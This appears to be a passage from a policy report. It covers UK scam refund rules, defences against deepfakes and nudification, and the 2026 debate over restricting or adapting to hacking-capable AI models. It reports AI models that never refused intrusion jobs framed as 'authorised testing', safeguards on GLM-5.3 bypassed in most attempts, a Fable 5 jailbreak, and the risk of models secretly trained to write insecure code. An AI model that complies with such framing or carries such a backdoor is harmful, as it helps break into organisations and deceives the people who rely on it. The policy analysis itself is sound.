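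A delay gives the bank time to talk to the customer. British banks have specialist teams for this, and their staff call it "breaking the spell". Once the money has left, the chances of recovering it are poor. Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's payments regulator commissioned, found that sending firms recovered only 16% of the money in refundable claims. Singapore's police did somewhat better in the first half of 2026, recovering over S$97.7 million, nearly a quarter of the amount lost, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *上半年诈骗案数量及损失减少 电商诈骗与社媒冒充却大增* (2026).

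### Making banks pay

Scams in which the victim makes the payment are called authorised push payment (APP) fraud. Since October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to refund most individual victims, as well as very small businesses and charities, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. The regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after parts of the banking industry objected, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. The lower limit covers more than 99% of refundable claims in full, although firms may deduct up to £100.

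The biggest change was for receiving firms, which had generally paid nothing before. In an invented example, mule accounts at a small payment firm receive £2 million a year in refundable scam payments. Previously, the firm had little financial reason to look for these accounts, but now it owes £1 million. A £300,000 monitoring system that stopped half the payments would save it £500,000, so the system would be worth buying. The water company in the earlier example had no such reason to protect itself.

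Firms seem to have responded. One firm outside the earlier voluntary refund scheme told Frontier Economics that the rule was "the main driver behind the investment" in its new controls. It added machine-learning models, holds on risky payments and closer monitoring of incoming money, and its losses were about 50% below forecast. The five firms in the market that had received the most scam money relative to their size cut that rate by 52% to 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by 23% at most, and some made no improvement.

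This pattern fits the idea that liability changed behaviour, since the worst firms had the most to lose. But firms with unusually bad figures often improve anyway, and some were adopting controls that their competitors already had. The rule also applied to every firm at once, so there was no unaffected group for comparison.

There is little sign that refunds have made customers careless. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that firms rejected 3% of claims over the first 18 months because the customer had not taken enough care. Some firms told Frontier Economics that the standard of care is hard to enforce, so this figure may miss some carelessness. A more convincing reason to doubt that refunds made customers careless is that only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the rule existed.

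### Did losses fall?

Frontier Economics estimates that APP fraud through the UK's main instant payment system fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year, compared with 2023. UK Finance reports that APP losses rose by 19% in 2025, from £484.0 million to £576.4 million. Both can be right, because Frontier Economics counts scams by the date of the payment, while UK Finance counts them by the date the bank closed the claim. If the teacher paid in June 2024 and her bank closed her claim in December 2025, Frontier Economics would count her £20,000 as a loss from before the rule, and UK Finance would count it as a loss from after the rule.

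Each method has a weakness. To make its figures comparable, Frontier Economics counted only scams that victims reported within six months, but investment scams may take 18 months on average to come to light. UK Finance (2026) objects that this leaves out much of the investment and romance fraud that is growing fastest. UK Finance's own total includes business and international payments that the refund rule doesn't cover.

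Newer figures make the fall look less likely to last. LBC's *Jump in APP scam losses* (2026) reports that UK Finance recorded £316 million of APP losses in the first half of 2026, up 22% on a year earlier. Late reporting may explain part of the rise in investment scams. It is a poor explanation for the 24% rise in purchase scam losses reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Authorized Push Payment Losses Surge 22% as Fraudsters Steal £660m* (2026), because victims usually notice those scams when the goods don't arrive. Fraud seems to be growing again, though the rule may still have kept losses lower than they would otherwise have been.

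Scammers may also have moved to payments that the rule doesn't cover. Losses through international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025, and losses through cryptocurrency exchanges rose from about £59 million to £153 million, though cryptocurrency losses were already rising before the rule. Frontier Economics estimates that the rule costs firms an extra £44 million to £56 million a year, which is less than the £73 million fall in fraud. But if the rule caused the whole increase in international scams, the net result would be between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year, even after counting scams that victims haven't yet reported.

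### Singapore and Australia

The UK is the only country that requires refunds for this kind of fraud, as Seers reports for Reuters. Singapore and Australia instead require firms to take certain precautions.

| Country | Who pays | Does it cover payments the victim made? | Reported losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK, since October 2024 | Sending and receiving firms, half each | Yes, within the UK | £484.0 million in 2024, £576.4 million in 2025 |
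| Singapore, since December 2024 | The bank if it failed in its duties, then the phone company if it did, otherwise the victim | No, only certain phishing scams in which the scammer makes the payment | S$1.1 billion in 2024, S$913.1 million in 2025 |
| Australia, law passed in February 2025 | Banks, phone companies or platforms that break their duties | Yes | About A$2.7 billion in 2023, A$2.0 billion in 2024 |

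Singapore's scam losses fell by another 17.9% in the first half of 2026, to S$410.6 million. Its shared-responsibility rules can't explain most of this drop, because they don't cover money that victims hand over themselves. Chua (2026) reports in *Over $410m lost to scams in first half of 2026* that eight in ten victims did this.

The police credit a wider campaign. In September 2025, they ordered Meta, Apple and Google to remove scam adverts and malicious accounts. In the first half of 2026, the authorities and their partners cut off 47,500 phone lines and 37,500 WhatsApp accounts and blocked over 52,200 websites. They also investigated more than 2,900 money mules and scammers. Losses to scammers posing as government officials fell by 31.7%, which is encouraging for defences against impersonation. With so many measures in place at once, nobody can tell how much each contributed. Some scammers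 have begun to avoid bank transfers by telling victims to hand over cash or valuables in person.

Australia's Scams Prevention Framework is broader. It can impose duties, backed by large fines, on social media and search advertising companies as well as banks and phone companies, but only once the government has designated their sector. Australia's scam losses had already fallen by about a quarter in 2024, before Parliament passed the law, so simply comparing losses before and after its passage would mistake an earlier trend for the framework's effect.

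British banks want platforms to share the cost of refunds too. UK Finance says that 58% of APP fraud cases in the first half of 2026 began online and 16% by phone or text. The banks would save money, but their argument is sound, because a platform that earns money from a scam advert and pays none of the refund has little reason to look for such adverts. Sharing intelligence with platforms can also help. When UK Finance did so with one large platform in a trial, detection of fraudulent adverts rose by 30%.

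### Proving that something is genuine

Another approach is to help people tell real media from fakes. With signed provenance, a camera or editing program attaches a record of a file's origin and edits. The camera or program computes a short code from the file's contents and signs it with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. The main standard is C2PA, and many companies show its records to users as "Content Credentials".

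A valid signature shows where a file came from, but a missing signature is almost no evidence of fraud, because billions of legitimate files have never had one. As with watermarks, a scammer can use a tool that adds no signature, or remove the signature afterwards. Signatures are more useful where the recipient can require them. For example, an insurer could accept only signed photographs of a damaged car, although someone could still use a genuine camera to photograph a fake picture.

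Platforms also have to preserve provenance records and show them to users. In October 2025, The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video with Content Credentials to eight platforms, and only YouTube told viewers that it wasn't real. For abusive images, the Singapore Consensus (Bengio et al.) describes standardisation and adoption as the main barriers for both such labels and detection tools.

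Detection tools look for traces of AI in the content itself, so they don't need the attacker's cooperation, but they often fail on material unlike their training examples. On Deepfake-Eval-2024, a benchmark of fakes that circulated online in 2024, open-source detectors scored 45 to 50% lower than on older tests, on a measure where guessing earns half the maximum score. Detectors have improved since, but so have generators, and an attacker can try a fake on a public detector before sending it. People can't easily catch what detectors miss. Barclays found that only one in three UK adults felt confident of recognising an AI-generated scam, according to LBC.

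Personhood credentials would check the account holder instead of the content. An issuer, such as a government, would confirm that someone is a real person and give them one credential. The person could then prove to a website that they hold a valid credential without revealing their name, and the website could limit each person to one account. This would make it harder to fill a WhatsApp group with invented investors. But a scammer could get a credential too, and could pay other people to use theirs. The number of money mules suggests that many people would agree to this. UK Finance members disrupted 12,438 mules in 2025.

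### Fake sexual images

"Nudification" tools turn ordinary photographs of people into fake sexual images. Bengio and colleagues list this among the kinds of AI misuse that have grown most sharply. The attacker needs only a photograph and a generator, which may run on a home computer, so there is no payment for a bank to delay. Defenders can try to stop people from getting the tools or sharing the images.

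The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. This duty applies no matter which model made the image. But the victim has to find the image first, and it can spread through a school within 48 hours. Platforms also have little time to check requests, so they may remove lawful images to be safe.

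From 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act will prohibit AI systems for making sexual images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban can prevent an image from being made, which matters because copies may remain on people's phones after an image is taken down. It has no enforcement record yet, but it should work best against companies that sell nudification apps or run image generators as a service, since regulators can fine them and app stores can remove their products.

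Earlier action against websites had some success. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 16 nudification sites in 2024, and by the following summer 10 of them had gone offline or become unavailable in California. Downloadable generators have been harder to suppress. In May 2025, under pressure from payment companies, the model-sharing site Civitai banned models made to imitate real people. Users then moved more than 5,000 of these models to Hugging Face, according to the news site 404 Media.

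Deterring casual users may still help considerably when many offenders are teenagers. When the offender already has a copy of the generator, the victim has to rely on fast removal of the image and on police who can identify whoever shared it. Bengio and colleagues also want developers to remove abusive material from training data and build image models whose safeguards survive retraining. These measures could help only with future models.

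## Delaying access or adapting to it: the policy dispute

Governments can try to keep dangerous AI capabilities from attackers or prepare for attackers to get them, and most people in the policy dispute want some of both. They disagree about how long anyone can keep a capability scarce, how much intrusion doing so would justify, and whether the attempt helps or hinders efforts to repair software and screen DNA orders.

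### The case for keeping dangerous models scarce

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that governments should keep the most dangerous AI capabilities away from terrorists and small hostile states. It calls this nonproliferation, a term from nuclear policy. The paper is by Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who founded the data company Scale AI.

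They would let a technology spread freely if it helps defenders more than attackers, and restrict it if it favours attackers and misuse could be catastrophic. They think AI favours attackers in biology and in attacks on infrastructure. A pathogen copies itself while scientists are still looking for a treatment. A power company may run software that nobody can repair for years, because the system can't be shut down or the software's maker has gone out of business. They make an exception for frequently updated programs such as Chrome, and Epoch AI's failure to break into Chrome with GLM-5.3 is consistent with this.

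They also cite Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise that killed 13 people in a 1995 sarin attack on Tokyo's subway, and argue that a similar group with AI could do far more harm. Their plan has three parts, and each showed a weakness in 2026.

| What to control | What they propose | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Licences for high-end chips, inspections, and chips that report their location and shut down if someone smuggles them | A criminal can run a strong model on one server, or steal access to someone else's |
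| Weights | Better protection against theft, and an international ban on publishing models with an expert's skill in virology | Companies have published the weights of their hacking-capable models on purpose |
| Safeguards | Refusal training, filters, customer checks, government tests, and liability for developers whose models cause serious harm | Most stop working once the weights are public |

Chip controls show the problem most clearly. Hendrycks and his co-authors say a chip could determine its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres. That would reveal a move from Singapore to China, but not that a criminal was renting the chip in Singapore. Toner, who opposes long-term nonproliferation, thinks export controls are useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement.

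Chip controls might still help indirectly, by slowing the companies that would otherwise publish dangerous weights. But Chinese developers stayed within months of the best US models despite such controls, and nobody knows how far behind they would have been without the controls. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), a guest article in AI Frontiers, cites reports of large-scale smuggling of advanced chips to China. It also notes that AI has no equivalent of enriched uranium, and that export controls provide time that someone then has to use.

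Toner thinks Hendrycks and his co-authors want indefinite control. They do propose tracking high-end chips until inspectors confirm the chips are out of use, which has no obvious end date. But they also call nonproliferation "not a permanent solution" to misuse, and say it gives governments time to strengthen infrastructure and stockpile protective equipment. The two sides therefore disagree less than they appear to. They differ mainly over how much time such controls can provide and how much they would burden everyone else.

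### Short delays and stronger defences

Toner accepts most of the argument for nonproliferation, including the claim that a single attack could kill thousands or even millions of people. She rejects its conclusion because falling costs would make indefinite control more and more intrusive and less effective. She prefers short delays that defenders use to prepare.

Toner concedes that her own approach, adaptation, could fail too. Several threats might arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption, geopolitical turmoil and the possible loss of control over AI systems. Even with a single threat, a new technique might suddenly make public models better at hacking, or infrastructure operators might find it too hard to change their practices. There are already signs of both problems. GLM-5.3 improved greatly at hacking without a new base model, and many water companies and schools have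 nobody to act on a warning. But Toner claims only that adaptation is a better use of effort than trying to restrict access indefinitely, so she would not see this as a refutation.

Toner has found that many people who call for nonproliferation want something milder, such as delaying open releases by a year or two. Leading open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking by only four to seven months, so to get a two-year delay, governments would have to persuade or force companies in several countries, including China, to hold off publishing their models.

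The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on resilience. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they set a high bar for what they call extraordinary government action. An action is more extraordinary if it responds to harm that hasn't happened yet, restricts people who aren't responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. They don't reject all such action. They regard chip export controls as modest and think voluntary testing before release could give defenders useful time.

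Supporters of adaptation fear that any serious attempt at nonproliferation would have to keep expanding. If a government restricted closed models, people would use open-weight ones instead, and the government might then want to license releases and control what researchers publish. They cite encryption as a precedent. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software because criminals could use it, and investigated a programmer for releasing some. Courts and later administrations undid most of these limits, and encryption now protects online banking.

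Their other precedent, programs that search for software flaws far faster than people can, is less convincing. These programs have been free for years, and defenders made them a standard tool. But attackers mostly still had to do the rest of the work themselves. A model such as GLM-5.3 can also write the exploit, and an agent can try it on hundreds of organisations. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI might again give attackers the advantage for a time, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk.

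They also admit that governments have neglected resilience because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, which the US government is bad at, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a company. This is the weakest part of their case, because the defences will be late if the government needs years to become competent at ordinary policy and open-weight models catch up within months.

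In *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, Rescorla (2026) reaches a similar view from the technical side. He thinks stopping sophisticated users from misusing AI is impractical. At best, restrictions on closed models force them to supply their own computers and accept slightly worse results from an open-weight model. He would therefore focus on what happens after the misuse, starting with securing the software in critical systems and open-source programs that no large company maintains. AI might help by rewriting old code in safer languages. Developers recently used Anthropic's Fable model to rewrite Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, in Rust in under two weeks, though it is less clear that such rewrites are more secure.

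Rescorla's argument is strongest for capabilities that are already public. It doesn't show that withholding the weights of a much more dangerous future model would be pointless. The argument also concerns sophisticated users, but many of the people who worry biosecurity experts are novices, who may be stopped by an obstacle that a skilled team could get past in a day.

### An attack before the defences are ready

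The most serious objection to relying on adaptation is that an attack may cause irreversible harm before defenses have adapted. Other hospitals can learn from the mistakes of a ransomware victim, but anything a government learns from an engineered pandemic would come too late for the people who died in it.

What matters for this objection is how long attackers have the capability before the defences work:

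*dangerous period = date the defences work − date attackers get the capability*

As an invented example, suppose a public model would give terrorists a 1% chance each year of causing a deadly pandemic, and that defences would cut that chance to almost nothing but take five years to build.

| Policy | Dangerous period | Chance of a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now and start on the defences now | 5 years | 4.9% |
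| Publish in two years and start on the defences now | 3 years | 3.0% |
| Publish in two years and start on the defences then | 5 years | 4.9% |
| Publish now and build the defences in three years | 3 years | 3.0% |

If such a pandemic would kill ten million people, the two-year delay would save about 190,000 lives on average, which could justify considerable inconvenience. But the delay has no benefit if nobody starts building the defences until the model is public. Building them two years faster does as much good as the delay, and it also protects against pathogens made without AI.

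So the objection supports only a temporary delay, and it is much stronger for biology than for most hacking. A narrow restriction also looks most practical in biology, since developers can filter virology out of the training data without making a model useless for other work. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a ban on publishing expert-level virology models, which would affect far fewer people than a ban on publishing capable models in general. But it would need China's agreement, and somebody would have to decide which models count as expert-level. DNA screening would still be necessary because, as Rescorla points out, defences against biological weapons will largely have to work in the physical world.

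### The US restriction of June 2026

The US government tried restricting access in June 2026. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, Amazon told senior White House officials on 12 June about a jailbreak for Fable 5, Anthropic's public model. That evening Anthropic announced that the Commerce Department had ordered it to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic complied by turning off both models for every customer.

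Within days, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download (on 13 June, according to SecureWorld's *Alert*). It was weaker than the best closed models, but attackers could use it without identifying themselves, while hospitals and software makers in the United States had lost Fable 5. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organised a letter from security leaders asking the government to reverse the order. He thought Mythos 5 was probably the best model for finding flaws, but that people exaggerated its lead.

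The government lifted the restriction on 30 June, after 18 days. Aspen Digital reports that Anthropic then described testing the same jailbreak on less capable commercial models, which implied that the order had singled out two models for a wider problem. Whether the order prevented any attacks is unknown. It may have stopped some people from using the jailbreak, but it didn't slow the development of new models. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Once And Future Fable #4*, relays a claim that Anthropic finished training a more capable version of Mythos in the meantime. He also says the National Security Agency, which defends US government systems, lost its access to Mythos.

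Besides delaying work, the order caused alarm in foreign capitals about depending on US companies whose products Washington could switch off, Hendrix reports. The Stimson Center warns that officials could use such restrictions as political leverage over companies. The order was extraordinary by each of Kapoor and Narayanan's standards: it responded to anticipated harm, it affected customers who had done nothing wrong, and the executive branch imposed it by letter.

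The order was still a poor test of nonproliferation as Hendrycks and his co-authors describe it, because it cut people off by nationality. They would check customers and let legitimate ones keep their access. Other delays in 2026 were more useful because somebody used the extra time.

| Delay | How long | Who had to wait | Who used the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's limited release of Mythos Preview | 143 days until GLM-5.3's weights were public | Attackers, and software makers outside the programme | About 50 partners searching their software for flaws |
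| US order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 18 days | All customers of both models | No defensive programme came with the order |
| Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3's weights | About two weeks | Everyone outside a small group of partners | The partners, and Z.ai, which worked on its safeguards |

The 143 days are only a rough measure of what Anthropic's choice achieved, since GLM-5.3 may not fully match Mythos Preview.

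### Proposals to limit Chinese open-weight models

In mid-July, the Trump administration was reportedly considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. The law and national security website Lawfare cites a source close to the administration who told Axios that leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. These companies have a security argument, but they also lose customers to free competing models.

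A ban could stop a US bank or hospital from using GLM-5.3, but it could hardly stop a criminal, who can get a copy abroad or use one already on their computer. For this reason, Rescorla considers restrictions on illicit use even less practical than restrictions on business use. The people most affected would be defenders such as Hugging Face's investigators, who relied on GLM-5.2. Losing US customers to a ban might discourage Chinese companies from publishing later models, but nobody has shown that it would.

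A better argument for narrower limits is that a developer could secretly train a model to write insecure code for particular customers, which Rescorla thinks outsiders would have great difficulty noticing. This risk is separate from misuse by the model's users, and it is a reason to keep some models out of military systems. Rescorla also wants trustworthy companies to publish good open-weight models, so that users have an alternative.

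The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US House introduced on 23 July, would require developers of the most powerful models to be able to slow them down or shut them off. That could work for a closed model, but no developer can shut off a copy running on someone else's computer.

### GLM-5.3 as a test of predictions

In April 2026, people made very different predictions about what would happen if attackers got a model like Mythos Preview. Lambert later collected some of the warnings. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global problems, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of it. Anthropic wrote that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security could be severe. Mowshowitz expected chaos.

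Albergotti (2026), in *Anthropic’s Mythos is a wake-up call for AI*, expected much less. He compared AI to better cutters for bicycle thieves in a city where many bikes have no lock, and concluded that thefts would rise "only marginally". Lambert's later claim that an open-weight Mythos in April would have been "more or less fine" was closer to this view.

By December, GLM-5.3 had been public for about three months. The evidence of damage that attackers did looks quite different from the evidence of damage that testers showed to be possible.

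| Evidence | AI model | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Break-ins at 395 organisations through PaperCut | A DeepSeek model, with OpenAI's Codex software | Observed damage |
| Break-ins at 10 organisations with the Cairn framework | GLM-5.2 and two DeepSeek V4 models | Observed damage |
| Attacks on websites through the PHP flaws | Closed models found the flaws; the attackers' models are unknown | Observed damage, with AI's part in the attacks unclear |
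| Theft of a file through six versions of Firefox | GLM-5.3 | Possible damage |
| Three of 13 simulated attacks completed | GLM-5.3 | Possible damage |
| 86% of planted flaws found per run | GLM-5.3 | Possible damage |

Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* (2026) describes the Cairn break-ins of August and September. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks think one person or a small team ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations, often giving the AI little more than a web address and a one-line goal. At a US teachers' union, the software logged access to more than a million members' records. The attackers told the models that every job was authorised testing, and the models never refused.

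The researchers believe, with moderate confidence, that the attackers were gathering intelligence for China. If so, nonproliferation aimed at terrorists and small states would not have stopped them. The attackers relied on weaknesses such as bad passwords and old flaws, so Albergotti was right that there were plenty of easy targets. But he overlooked how much AI reduces the work of trying each one. Operators' time used to limit how many organisations they could attack at once, and that limit is disappearing.

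The last row of the table comes from a test that the Israeli company A Security published on 23 November. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports that GLM-5.3 was the only one of seven models to find every planted flaw at least once in three runs. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, at $0.81 per flaw, compared with at least $9.54 for the closed models. The test included OpenAI, Google and xAI models but none from Anthropic, and the cost figures exclude parts of the work.

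None of the observed damage in the table has a confirmed link to GLM-5.3. This is only weak evidence that criminals aren't using the model, since investigators often can't identify which model was used in an attack. Still, attackers have not brought down a country's power or banking system, so the most alarming predictions have not come true so far.

This doesn't establish that Lambert was right about April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, defenders had spent almost five months using Mythos Preview to find flaws. An attacker with the same model in April would have faced software that still had all of those flaws. The delay that Lambert thought unnecessary may partly explain the calm after August. Or break-ins may be harder to turn into large-scale harm than the people who gave the warnings assumed. The evidence isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

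Lambert reconsidered his claim on 30 October, after "Black October". He largely stood by it, but said he should have explained what he meant by "fine". He expects technology companies to have to work much harder, which he now distinguishes from public infrastructure failing. He also notes that an exploit is only one step in an attack. Lambert takes reports of overstretched emergency responders as a sign that the system is working, but the reports could equally mean that it has little capacity left for something worse.

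The warnings were no more precise. "Disaster" and "chaos" could describe a month of emergency repairs or a national blackout. It would be better to predict, for example, how many hospitals cyberattacks will close for more than a day in the year after a model's release, and how many would have closed anyway.

### Excuses for developers and false confidence in safeguards

Some people worry that emphasizing resilience makes it too easy for AI companies to avoid responsibility. Kapoor and Narayanan consider it an advantage that resilience imposes no costs on those companies, but other people then have to pay. A rural hospital, for example, might have to hire a security firm because a developer published a dangerous model.

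Developers' choices still affect how easily a model can be misused. Fasano and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic was testing a competitor's model, and an attacker with the weights could have removed the refusals anyway. But many people use GLM-5.3 through hosting services, where better safeguards would stop at least the attackers with the least skill.

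Hendrycks and his co-authors would make developers partly liable by default when someone uses their models to cause serious harm. Britain's refund rule for bank fraud suggests that liability can change behaviour, since the payment firms with the worst records improved most. Liability would be harder to apply to AI, because a bank knows which account received the money, but a hospital may never find out which model its attackers used, and the developer may be in another country. Liability could work better against companies that host models and keep records of their customers. A government could also require the largest developers to help pay for public defences, whether or not anyone can trace an attack to them.

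Others worry instead that restrictions make people feel safer than they are. Kapoor and Narayanan compare nonproliferation to a dam, arguing that if a breakthrough makes powerful models cheap to train, the damage will be greater where nobody has prepared. Joshua Saxe similarly argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that the debate should move beyond denying attackers access to the best models. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, thinks the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies had accepted by June that they could no longer keep these capabilities from malicious users.

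Aspen Digital found that Washington had put restricting models ahead of helping infrastructure operators, which is some evidence of misplaced effort. But nobody has measured whether restrictions cause operators to prepare less, and the release of Mythos Preview is a counterexample, because Anthropic restricted the model while giving partners a reason and a tool to repair their software. Governments could tie any future delay to similar repairs by naming, before it starts, who will get access, which systems they will repair and when the delay will end.
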